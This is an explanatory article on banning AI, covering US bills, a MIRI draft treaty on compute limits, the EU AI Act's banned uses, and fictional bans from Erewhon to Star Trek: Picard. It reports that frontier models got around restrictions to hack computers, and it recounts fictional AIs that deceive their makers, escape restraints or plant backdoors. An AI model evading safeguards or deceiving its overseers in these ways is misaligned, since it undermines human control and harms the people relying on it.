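# Banning Artificial Intelligence in Fiction and in Policy

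## What a ban on AI can mean

A ban on artificial intelligence (AI) is a legal rule that forbids building, releasing or using some kind of AI system. Novelists have imagined such rules since 1872, and legislators began to draft them in earnest in the 2020s. In Todd McAulty's novel *The Robots of Gotham* (2018), the United States outlaws the development of AI and soon afterwards, according to Publishers Weekly's review, loses a short war to fascist countries led by robots. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would permanently forbid AI that exceeds human cognitive ability and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), described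 the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

McAulty's America gives up AI development altogether. Sanders and Casar want to ban a system that nobody has built yet and pause work on the systems most similar to it. People use "AI ban" for both of these, and for milder rules that companies in Europe already have to follow.

### Four kinds of ban

The mildest kind is a use ban. It forbids certain things people do with AI, such as police scanning the faces in a crowd, but lets anyone build the software. The European Union (EU) has one in force.

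A second kind of ban forbids building any system above some level of capability or computation. Sanders and Casar's bill sets the level by capability, compared with that of a human being. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets it by the amount of arithmetic that goes into making the system, and its draft treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the race to superintelligence. A developer knows roughly how much arithmetic a run will take before starting it, but finds out what the system can do only once it exists, or at best partway through. However, the amount of arithmetic is only a stand-in for the danger, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows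 how much of it would produce a dangerous system.

A pause, or moratorium, stops development until a set date or until a condition is met. An open letter of March 2023 called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the Senate in March, would bar new AI data centers until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI's dangers. The findings in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium* text quote the 2023 letter and a later statement whose signatories want a "prohibition" on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. That prohibition is a pause because it can end, though Scher and colleagues, who start from the same statement,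 think the halt might last decades. Even a "permanent" statute lasts only until a later legislature repeals it, so bans and pauses differ less than their names suggest. The length of a conditional pause depends heavily on who decides that the condition has been met.

The fourth kind forbids machine intelligence altogether. Such bans are common in fiction, but the proposals in Congress and the MIRI draft are much narrower. Scher and colleagues want people to keep the AI they already have and would not restrict training runs below 10^22 operations. Real proposals also combine different kinds of ban. The Sanders and Casar bill, for example, would permanently ban one class of system and pause another.

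### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its makers train its behavior rather than write it by hand. They start with a neural network, a very large mathematical function with hundreds of billions to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. An automated process then has the network predict what comes next in data, mostly text and computer code, and after each batch adjusts the weights to make the next predictions slightly better. Over trillions of words, the network learns grammar, facts, and a good deal of what looks like reasoning.

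After this first stage, the network is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. The developers then fine-tune it by training it further on chosen examples, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks that a program can score. This training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

Nobody can inspect a finished network to see why it made a given choice, as Scher and colleagues stress, or set its goals by editing the weights by hand. A legislator therefore cannot order a company to delete a dangerous ability the way a programmer deletes a faulty line of code. The Sanders and Casar bill would have its new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which may be harder than it sounds. The ingredients used to build a network are easier to control.

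Chips are the most tangible of them. Frontier training needs thousands of specialized processors, which are expensive and which few companies can make, so a government has some hope of finding and counting them. Sanders's data center bill would apply to the buildings that house the chips.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the time they run. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. A thousand chips running at that speed would reach 10^24 operations, the limit in the MIRI draft, in about twelve days. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took around four times that many operations, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use.

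Algorithms are methods for turning compute and data into ability. Better algorithms yield a more capable model from the same number of operations, so a fixed compute limit becomes less restrictive as researchers learn more. This is why the MIRI draft restricts some research as well as hardware. The research restrictions are the hardest part of the proposal to picture in operation, because an algorithm is an idea rather than a physical object.

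Some limited rules on data already exist. EU law, for example, forbids companies to build facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet. Fine-tuning is harder to regulate. It costs far less than the initial training run, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it after release, so a rule that covers only the initial run would not apply to it.

### AGI, superintelligence and the models of late 2026

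Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across nearly all mental tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), also called superintelligence, greatly exceeds people at nearly all of them. There is no agreed test for either, and drafters define them slightly differently.

Small differences in wording can greatly change what a ban covers. Sanders and Casar's early summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which includes AGI. By the time they introduced the bill, a system had to exceed people across most domains, according to the sponsors' release in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system that could disempower humanity, whatever its other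 abilities. On 3 September, the day Sanders announced the legislation, OpenAI released its Astra model. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought Astra might qualify as AGI. If it does, the earlier wording would have banned a product already on the market.

By December 2026 the strongest models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, could work as agents, carrying out long computer tasks with little supervision. They often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and did a growing share of the research there. According to the sponsors' release, models have also got around restrictions to hack into computers and have created viruses never seen before.

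The MIRI group worries most about the share of AI research done by AI systems. If AI systems build more capable ones, which then build the next generation, the people in charge could lose control of the progress. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. Scher and colleagues fear superintelligence above all, but they would stop development before any AGI that can automate AI research, because they think a ban that waits for superintelligence would come too late.

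### Use bans already in force

The EU's AI Act has the broadest set of use bans now in force. Its Article 5 forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use AI for a list of practices, and the original eight have been illegal since 2 February 2025. They are:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring, which means rating people by their conduct or character
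- predicting that a particular person will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of facial images for recognition databases
- reading emotions at work or in schools
- sorting people into sensitive categories by their biometric data
- live facial recognition by police in public places

Most of these have exceptions, some of them fine-grained. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* gives examples from the European Commission's guidance. Workplace software may detect that an employee is smiling but may not infer that she is happy. Software may also detect a professional driver's fatigue, because fatigue counts as a physical state. Police can seek authorization to use live facial recognition in cases of serious crime such as terrorism, but not to identify a shoplifter or see who attends a busy festival.

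*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the Act prohibits practices rather than the technology itself. The Act also exempts research before a product reaches the market, and systems that serve only military, defense or national security purposes. Article 5 does not limit how powerful a model a European company can train. Using that model inside the company is less clear-cut, because the Commission's guidance counts in-house deployment as putting a system into service. Even then, the company would break the rule only by engaging in one of the listed practices.

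Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A year after the prohibitions took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action, so there is very little experience yet of how the bans affect companies that break them. The Forum says the power to enforce them began in August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives August 2026. The dates probably refer to different chapters of the Act, because the one on penalties took effect a year before the one on market surveillance.

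Article 5's list of banned practices grew in 2026. Most of the member states that the Commission consulted had seen no need for additions. One suggested adding AI built to write harmful malware, but the Commission declined for now because other EU law seemed to cover it. Only new legislation can change Article 5, and legislators nevertheless passed an amending regulation that took effect in July. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

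These two additions come closer to a rule about building AI than the original eight do. Under the European Union's amending text, a provider breaks the law if its system exists to make such material, or if the system's design or training makes such output foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the provider has no adequate safeguards. The law firm William Fry, in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), points out that capability alone is not enough for a breach. Its examples of safeguards, taken from the regulation's recitals, are cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A company with a general-purpose image generator therefore now has to consider Article 5 while training the model. Users break the rule only if they set out to make the material.

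National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the new bans. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day the Commission sent questions about "nudification" apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under a separate law on online platforms. The Commission's guidelines on the bans are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. The regulation that introduced the bans also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to December 2027 and later.

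Some American cities have banned a single AI technology, facial recognition, but their bans differ in scope. In 2019, San Francisco barred its own departments, including the police, from using it. Portland, Oregon, banned its use in 2020 by both city departments and private businesses in places open to the public. Shops in San Francisco could therefore still scan their customers' faces, while shops in Portland could not.

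### One name for two things

Since the autumn of 2026, the word "superintelligence" has had a second official meaning in the United States. On 22 September, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the country should stop saying "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill the next day. On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

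The order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers. The full text, printed in the Hindustan Times's *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. According to Mondaq's legal summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, that broad definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, which would seem to include spam filters. The White House has already applied the term to America.gov, a portal that answers questions about government services, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

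Campaigners, by contrast, use "superintelligence" to mean a system that surpasses humans, which nobody has yet built. Someone who knew only the federal usage could read "ban superintelligence" as a demand to shut down systems already in use, such as the government's help desk. The legal effect is limited so far, because the order doesn't change any statutes and the Sanders and Casar bill has its own definition. But the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition that reflects the abilities of current frontier systems. If Congress adopted such a definition, "Super Intelligence" in federal law would mean something companies already sell, and anyone drafting a ban on what campaigners mean by the word would need a new term.

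Anyone who wants to ban AI, in a novel or in a legislature, needs a reason for the ban and some idea of which machines are dangerous and who has to be persuaded. The drafters must then specify what is illegal, for whom, and the penalty for breaking the law. They have to set a limit on computing power and decide which research counts as dangerous, and inspectors need a way to tell whether a distant data center is complying. If only one country passes the law, its neighbors may continue developing AI, so other governments need reasons to join and to stay. Unless the ban is permanent, someone also has to decide when it is safe to lift and work out what people will have gone without in the meantime.

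## Bans on thinking machines in fiction, from Erewhon to Star Trek

Fiction writers who ban thinking machines have had to settle many of the same questions as people drafting a real law, though they can leave out how the ban is enforced. The oldest of these bans, in the English novelist Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, is also one of the most detailed. Butler gave it a cut-off date and a penalty, described a civil war over it, and wrote its repeal thirty years later.

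### Samuel Butler's 271 years

Butler was running a sheep farm in New Zealand when *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter "Darwin Among the Machines" on 13 June 1863, signed "Cellarius". Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied its theory to machinery. He treated the lever as the common ancestor and the watch as the small, refined descendant of the bulky medieval clock. People did the selecting by keeping and improving the machines that served them best. Butler wrote that machines were changing far faster than animals, and that engineers kept giving them more power to regulate themselves. In time, he predicted, they would be the superior race, and people would live under them roughly as horses and dogs live under people.

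Butler expected machines to look after people, since they would need people to build, feed and repair them. He still urged his readers to destroy every machine at once and go back to the primeval condition of the race. He proposed no law and no enforcer, and he closed by treating the objection that people could no longer do without machines as proof that they were already slaves. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this. The newspaper that published the letter called it the most notable of his contributions in a 1935 article also headed *Darwin Among the Machines*.

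In *Erewhon* (1872), Butler imagined a country with laws against machines. The narrator crosses a mountain range and finds people living much as Europeans did in the twelfth or thirteenth century, though one of their main roads runs along an old railway bed. A magistrate finds a watch in his pocket, looks at it with hatred, and takes him to a museum full of smashed steam engines. The narrator later learns that the country had been well ahead of Victorian England before a professor wrote a book against machines and persuaded most of his countrymen.

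Butler prints long extracts from this "Book of the Machines". The professor begins with the young earth, a hot and lifeless ball on which consciousness would have seemed impossible. Since consciousness arose anyway, he argues, a further kind of mind may yet arise from things that show little sign of it now. He then disputes the distinction between the mechanical and the conscious. A flytrap closes on a fly but ignores a drop of rain, and a potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots toward the window. If these actions are only mechanical, perhaps human thought is too. Machines seem unable to reproduce, but they already help to make other machines, and people help them reproduce as bumblebees help red clover by pollinating it.

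The professor in *Erewhon* fears the speed at which machines are changing rather than any existing machine, and he doesn't trust the moral sense of any of them. He therefore wants to destroy the more advanced ones while people still can, even though he admits they are harmless in themselves. The MIRI researchers reason similarly when they propose stopping development before AGI, but their case doesn't depend on machines becoming conscious. Butler also includes a rival writer, who replies that machines are merely extra limbs and that man is a "machinate mammal", but who loses the argument.

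The resulting law abolished all machinery that had not been in use for more than 271 years and forbade any further invention or improvement. The parties agreed on that figure after years of haggling, much of it over the mangle, a laundry press that washerwomen liked. They finally ruled the mangle dangerous, and 271 years was just enough to exclude it. An age limit is easy to apply because an official needs to know only how old a design is and doesn't have to judge what it might turn into. But it also bans many harmless machines.

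Anyone who broke Erewhon's ban on machines counted, by a legal fiction, as a typhus patient. This was a severe penalty because Erewhon's courts imprison people for being ill, while practitioners called straighteners treat embezzlers sympathetically. A years-long civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" is said to have halved the population. The anti-machinists used newly invented weapons because the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion insisted on every known improvement in the art of war. After winning, the anti-machinists wrecked the workshops and burned the engineering books.

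By the time of the narrator's visit, some four or five hundred years later (Butler gives both figures), the ban hardly needs enforcing. Scholars collect old machines as antiquities, and no sane person would think of using them. The narrator's hosts assure him that breaches are so rare that the law can be lenient with a stranger. He still gets into trouble over his watch, and an essay in Sci Phi Journal notes that he may face trial for reintroducing machinery.

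In Butler's sequel, *Erewhon Revisited* (1901), the ban is gone, though nobody has refuted the professor's book. The Erewhonians had taken the narrator's escape by balloon for a miracle and founded a religion on him, Sunchildism. The King would accept it as the state religion only if the professors negotiating with him accepted the repeal of the laws against machinery. He expected new industry to fill his treasury, and the Queen wanted a watch. The professors fought the repeal, but they yielded because the new religion had given their allies a good deal of authority. Twenty years after the flight, workers from an iron and steel plant march with a banner that reads "Science as well as Sunchildism".

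### Asimov's ban on robots at home

Isaac Asimov gave his ban an economic motive. In *I, Robot* (1950), the robot psychologist Susan Calvin recalls that labor unions opposed robots as competition for jobs and that some religious groups also objected. Between 2003 and 2007, she says, most governments banned robots on Earth for any purpose except scientific research. Asimov mentions no disaster that led to the ban. His robots obey the Three Laws of Robotics, which put human safety first, and he plainly regards the public's fear of them as a mistake.

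The ban applies only on Earth, so the manufacturer, United States Robots and Mechanical Men, keeps building robots and sends them to Mercury and the asteroids. Many of the plots follow the small human crews who deal with malfunctions there. The ban also covers only robots. By the last story in the book, "The Evitable Conflict", governments have handed the world economy to the Machines, giant stationary computers with the same kind of artificial brain as the robots. Calvin concludes that the Machines are already secretly steering humanity for its own good.

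Asimov saw that such a law would also need a way to tell who is a robot. In "Evidence", a politician accuses Stephen Byerley, a rival who is running for mayor, of being a robot that looks human. Byerley refuses an X-ray, citing his right to privacy. His opponents can't prove their case, and he wins the election.

A later story, "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), is about getting rid of the ban. The company asks an advanced robot how to make the public accept its products. After consulting another robot of the same model, it recommends starting with tiny artificial birds and insects. Their brains would be too simple to need the Three Laws, and people would welcome them for jobs such as pest control. Once the public is used to these, the exemption could be widened step by step to larger robots. But the company should not have trusted the two robots, which have privately decided that they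 count as human beings under the Laws.

### Dune's commandment

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) is set about ten thousand years after a ban on thinking machines that still holds. Herbert's glossary, which Neo Encyclopedia Wiki reproduces in part, defines the Butlerian Jihad as a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots". It began 201 years before the founding of the Spacing Guild, which controls travel between the stars, and lasted nearly a century. One sentence from it remains in the Orange Catholic Bible, the main scripture of Herbert's future empire: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

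Herbert wrote little about how the revolt began. His clearest explanation comes from the Reverend Mother Mohiam, an elder of the Bene Gesserit, a sisterhood that trains its members in mental and physical control and meddles in imperial politics. She tells the young hero, Paul Atreides, that people once "turned their thinking over to machines" in the hope of becoming free, but that this only let other people with machines enslave them. She says this in the novel's opening chapter, although the article *Sci-Fi’s Greatest Quote of All-Time Feels Even More Terrifying Today* (2026) places her lines in an appendix.

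When Paul quotes the commandment, Mohiam says it should have forbidden machines that "counterfeit" a human mind. Herbert doesn't develop the point, but her wording could change the law a good deal. A ban on likeness might cover a pocket calculator, which does something that minds do, while a ban on counterfeits would more naturally apply to machines that pass for a mind or that people use in place of one.

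Other passages in Herbert's books fit her account. In Appendix II, "The Religion of Dune", he writes that the masses overthrew the god of machine-logic and adopted a new principle, that man may not be replaced. (*The Muslimness of Dune* (2021) reads this appendix closely for its debts to Islam.) In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), the emperor Leto II, who carries his ancestors' memories, says the Jihad attacked a "machine-attitude" as much as the machines. The essay *On the Origins of Dune's Butlerian Jihad* similarly says that some people used machines to enslave the rest, and that the enslavers in turn became slaves to machine logic.

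This motive also explains why Herbert's ban covers even simple computers. Such a broad ban would be excessive as a defense against a rebellious superintelligence, but it makes much more sense if the danger is that people stop thinking for themselves and come to depend on whoever owns the machines.

The glossary lists conscious robots among the Jihad's enemies, so Herbert did imagine machines with minds of their own. Leto also describes a weapon that the engineers of the planet Ix once considered, a hunter with a machine mind that would improve itself and keep destroying until no life was left. Herbert evidently thought autonomous machines could be dangerous, but his history of the Jihad includes no machine uprising.

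It is less certain that Herbert took the name from Samuel Butler. *A Butlerian Hauntology*, a scholarly article, traces the Jihad to the "Book of the Machines" in *Erewhon*. According to the Neo Encyclopedia Wiki, he may have borrowed the name, and some readers of *Dune* consider it a coincidence. The reasons for the two bans also differ, since Butler's professor feared what machines would become, while Mohiam blames the people who owned them.

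Much of *Dune* is about the people who do the work of computers after computers are outlawed. Mentats are human computers, trained from childhood to memorize, calculate and advise the noble houses. The Guild's navigators take huge doses of spice, a drug that gives them a limited view of the future, so they can steer ships safely between the stars. Mohiam says proudly that the revolt took away a crutch and forced human minds to develop.

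Herbert's ban was supposed to stop a minority from ruling through machines, but it also made a few other people very powerful. The Guild has a monopoly on interstellar travel because no one may build a machine to replace its navigators, who depend on spice, a drug found only on the desert planet Arrakis. Anyone who can cut off the spice can bring the empire to a halt, and Paul wins the throne by threatening to do so.

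In *Dune*, Herbert is vague about how the ban on thinking machines is enforced. The penalty for making one is death, but no inspector appears in the novel, and the ban survives mostly as a religious taboo. He is far more exact about the ban on using nuclear weapons against people. Under the Great Convention, a house that does so can expect the other houses to obliterate its planet. Even this rule has a loophole. Paul blasts a pass through a mountain range with atomic weapons and argues that he has kept the rule because his target was a natural feature of the desert.

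The people of Ix make their living from this kind of argument. In the glossary, Herbert ranks Ix and another planet, Richese, as supreme in machine culture, and mentions an imaginary history of how the two escaped the worst of the Jihad. Ixian products seem to comply with the commandment, though some only barely, and customers want them. Leto II, whom his subjects worship as a god, privately uses an Ixian device to record his thoughts. By *Heretics of Dune* (1984), the Ixians are selling navigation machines that can do a Guild navigator's job. Nobody has repealed the commandment, but obeying it has become less profitable.

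After Herbert died in 1986, his son Brian Herbert and the novelist Kevin J. Anderson told the story of the Jihad itself in the *Legends of Dune* trilogy (2002–2004), and they changed the enemy. Twenty ambitious people who call themselves Titans use thinking machines to seize an old, stagnant empire. After a century or so, a computer network named Omnius, to which the Titans have given too much autonomy, overthrows them and rules most of humanity for about 900 years. The remaining free worlds fight back in a crusade that lasts roughly a hundred years. They win by attacking every machine-held planet with nuclear weapons, which also kills millions of human slaves.

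A little of the father's idea survives in the Titans, who used machines to rule other people. But the war is now a machine conquest followed by a human reconquest, and the ban exists to prevent another Omnius, which again makes the ban on simple computers hard to explain. The order of events also changes, with the ban starting before the Jihad in the earliest prequels, according to Dune Wiki's *The Butlerian Jihad*. In another version, summarized by the Neo Encyclopedia Wiki, the revolt begins when an AI aborts the healthy fetus of a woman named Jehanne Butler. That story goes back to *The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984), a companion volume published while Herbert was alive.

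The later books by Brian Herbert and Anderson also supply the missing enforcers and ending. In *Mentats of Dune* (2014), fanatical mobs of "Butlerians" attack technology, and an industrialist pays for an army of cyborgs to resist them. In *Hunters of Dune* (2006) and *Sandworms of Dune* (2007), which conclude the original series, the ban fails after thousands of years because the crusaders missed a copy of the machine overmind, which returns to exterminate humanity.

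### From Neuromancer to Star Trek: Picard

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), AI is legal, but the law forbids what people in the 2020s call recursive self-improvement. Rich families and corporations own AI systems, and one system, Wintermute, even has a limited form of Swiss citizenship. The Turing Registry, an agency named after the computing pioneer Alan Turing, keeps track of them all. If a system starts trying to make itself smarter, the Turing police will wipe it, and every AI has a destructive device wired into it for that purpose.

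In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), an AI called Wintermute recruits people to break the law that limits its intelligence. It wants to merge with a second AI owned by the same family but can't remove its own restraints. One of its recruits is Case, a hacker with a damaged nervous system, who works in return for a cure. Three agents of the Turing police, who enforce the law, arrest Case for conspiring to augment an artificial intelligence. The agents understand the danger, but Wintermute kills them by taking over nearby machines. The merger succeeds, and the human characters' lives stay much the same. Gibson describes no catastrophe that led to the law, only a general distrust of AI.

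Iain M. Banks imagined a harsher ban in *The Algebraist* (2004). A galactic government called the Mercatoria has outlawed AI since a war against the machines, and its forces hunt down any that remain. Some survivors hide among the Dwellers, an ancient species in the atmospheres of gas giants whom the Mercatoria can't effectively police, and another works as the head gardener on the hero's family estate. Banks was better known for his Culture novels, in which AIs run a utopia, and in this book he sympathizes with the hunted AIs.

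In the 2003 miniseries *Battlestar Galactica*, twelve human colonies have banned AI research after a war with the Cylons, robots they had built as workers and soldiers. The Cylons left under an armistice, and no one has seen them for forty years. By now the colonists find the law a nuisance. Gaius Baltar, a celebrated scientist, tells a television interviewer that it is an outdated leftover from the war. He has let his lover help him write the fleet's navigation software, unaware that she is a Cylon in human form and has built a back door into the code.

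When the Cylons attack, they use the back door to switch off the colonies' warships and destroy most of them. The battlestar *Galactica* survives because its commander has never let anyone network its computers. The colonists have kept their law, but the Cylons have spent forty years improving themselves where it doesn't apply. The United States has the same problem in *The Robots of Gotham*. Caution, which has faded everywhere except on one obsolete ship, protects the colonists more than the law does. In the series finale, in 2009, the survivors settle on a new planet and give up nearly all their technology. The last scene is set 150,000 years later in modern New York, where people have started building robots again.

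In the 2007 video game *Mass Effect*, whether software is legal depends on whether it is self-aware. The Citadel Council, an alliance of species that governs much of the galaxy, restricts true AI but permits "virtual intelligence", which can hold a conversation and guide tourists around a space station but is not self-aware. The standard warning against true AI is the story of the geth. A species called the quarians built the geth as simple laborers that could share processing power over a network, then kept adding to their abilities. Eventually the linked geth became intelligent enough to ask questions about their own existence. The quarians panicked and tried to shut them all down, lost the war that followed, and have lived aboard a fleet of ships ever since.

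The quarians had not set out to create an AI. Their machines became AIs gradually, and the quarians could not have said exactly when. Any rule that classifies systems by what they are or what they can do has this difficulty. Players also meet a military VI on the Moon that has turned against its operators, and an illegal AI that a thief set up to skim money from gambling machines. In the second game, a secretive organization called Cerberus installs a restrained AI in the hero's ship. The crew later removes the restraints, and the AI becomes a loyal colleague. In the third game (2012), the player chooses the ending and can destroy all synthetic life or merge it with organic life.

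The ban in *Star Trek: Picard* (2020) is fourteen years old when the story begins. In 2385, android workers on Mars killed their human colleagues and destroyed a shipyard and the fleet that was going to evacuate the Romulans from an exploding star. The United Federation of Planets responded by outlawing the creation of synthetic life-forms. Holograms with lively personalities remain legal, and so does theoretical work. Agnes Jurati, a researcher at the Daystrom Institute, can publish and run simulations but can't build anything. Her former colleague Bruce Maddox has disappeared, and it turns out he helped create a community of living androids on a remote planet.

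The scriptwriters then reveal that the ban was based on a deception. A secret Romulan order, the Zhat Vash, had sabotaged the workers on Mars to frighten the Federation into a ban, and one of its agents, as head of Starfleet Security, is responsible for enforcing it. The order's members sincerely believe that advanced synthetic life will summon a far more powerful machine civilization that wipes out organic beings, and they are nearly proved right. The androids start to send the summons, but stop when Jean-Luc Picard, the retired admiral at the center of the series, persuades one of them that people can be trusted. The Federation lifts the ban soon afterwards, which the scriptwriters mention only in passing, and no character asks whether another group of androids might send the summons.

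### How the bans compare

| Work | What is illegal | Reason | What stays legal | How the ban fails or ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Erewhon* (1872) | Machines in use for 271 years or less; all invention | Machines may evolve to rule people | Older machines | The King forces a repeal in the 1901 sequel |
| *I, Robot* (1950) | Robots on Earth | Jobs, religious objections | Research; robots in space | The Machines take over planning anyway |
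| *Dune* (1965) | Machines like a human mind | People enslaved others with them | Other machinery | Ixian devices wear it down |
| *Neuromancer* (1984) | AI that makes itself smarter | General distrust | Registered AI | An AI hires people to free it |
| *Battlestar Galactica* (2003) | AI research | War with the Cylons | Ordinary computers | The Cylons return |
| *The Algebraist* (2004) | All AI | War with machines | Computers that don't think | AIs survive in hiding |
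| *Mass Effect* (2007) | Self-aware AI | The geth revolt | Virtual intelligence | Secret projects; the player decides |
| *Star Trek: Picard* (2020) | Making synthetic life-forms | The attack on Mars | Holograms, theory | The Federation lifts it |

Five of the eight bans follow a war, a revolt or an attack. A catastrophe lets a writer explain in a sentence why a whole civilization agreed to give something up. Butler had only a persuasive book to motivate his law, so he needed a civil war to get it adopted. Asimov relied on unions and churches, and his ban covers only one planet. All eight writers or teams also left some machinery legal, probably for practical reasons as much as political ones, since it is hard to run a spaceship, or write a story set on one, without machinery that calculates.

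Dedicated enforcers are rarer. Gibson's and Banks's stories have officers whose job is to hunt illegal AI, while most of the others leave enforcement to magistrates, religion or a general military. Secret work or hidden machines drive the plot in most of the later stories, and a handful of people usually keep the secret: Wintermute's hired crew, Baltar and his lover, Maddox and his collaborators.

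A story that mentions a forbidden machine usually has to show it. If everyone obeys the ban, the characters have nothing to discover and the audience never sees the machine that people feared. *Dune* is a partial exception. The Dune Wiki describes the Jihad as a useful plot device, because a universe that has rejected conscious machines and returned to something like feudalism lets Herbert concentrate on society and philosophy. His ban holds for ten thousand years because he needed the computers to stay away. Legislators can learn little from whether a fictional ban succeeds or fails, because the author chose the result that the story required.

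The bans in fiction also fail in ways that suit a script. A scientist with a hidden laboratory works well because a few characters can find him and argue with him. A frontier data center is harder to hide and much less interesting to film.

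## Real calls to stop AI development, 2000 to 2026

In 1863 Samuel Butler urged people to destroy every machine, though he may have been joking. Bill Joy was serious when he asked scientists in April 2000 to give up whole lines of research. Campaigners, scientists and politicians have since asked for bans, pauses and slower progress, and news reports often treat these as the same thing.

### Joy's relinquishment and Kurzweil's reply

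Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) and robotics in his Wired magazine essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He expected computers powerful enough for human-level robots by about 2030. His main worry was that all three technologies could produce things that copy themselves, such as engineered germs or machines, which could keep spreading, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also thought that small groups could misuse these technologies, because they would need knowledge more than the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons require.

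Joy proposed relinquishment, or "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the United States' decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. An international treaty followed in 1972. He wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to speak up when colleagues broke it. He admitted that checking compliance would be hard, since the technologies he wanted to limit have far more commercial uses than biological weapons and companies like to keep their designs secret.

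Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, had set Joy worrying in 1998 by telling him that people would merge with robots. Kurzweil replied to Joy in an essay, *Promise and Peril* (2001), and at greater length in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He accepted much of what Joy said about the dangers but thought it impossible to give up broad fields of research. He argued that nanotechnology comes from thousands of small and mostly harmless improvements, so there is no single project to cancel. In his view, only a totalitarian government could stop them all, and even then the least responsible people would continue the work underground. He added that defensive software had mostly controlled computer viruses, which also copy themselves.

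Kurzweil did support what he called fine-grained relinquishment. Nanotechnology researchers, for example, could agree never to build machines that can copy themselves in the wild. In 2005 he and Joy agreed on one narrow case. In *Recipe for Destruction*, an opinion article in The New York Times, they criticized the US government for publishing the full genome of the 1918 flu virus.

No government adopted Joy's broader proposal. Congress went the other way on nanotechnology and wrote a national research program into law in 2003.

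### The six-month pause of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which other experts would audit. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium.

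The signatories feared propaganda, the loss of jobs, and nonhuman minds that might eventually replace people. They also cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that point had arrived.

The Future of Life Institute counts 31,810 signatures on its open letter calling for a pause. The signatories include Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, whose research institute announced his signature in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI explained in TIME that he refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Others evidently thought it asked for much more than it did, because within days the institute had to explain in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not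 want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

No laboratory paused. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Musk himself announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter. Aguirre reported more action by governments. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, and the EU had already proposed its law in 2021.

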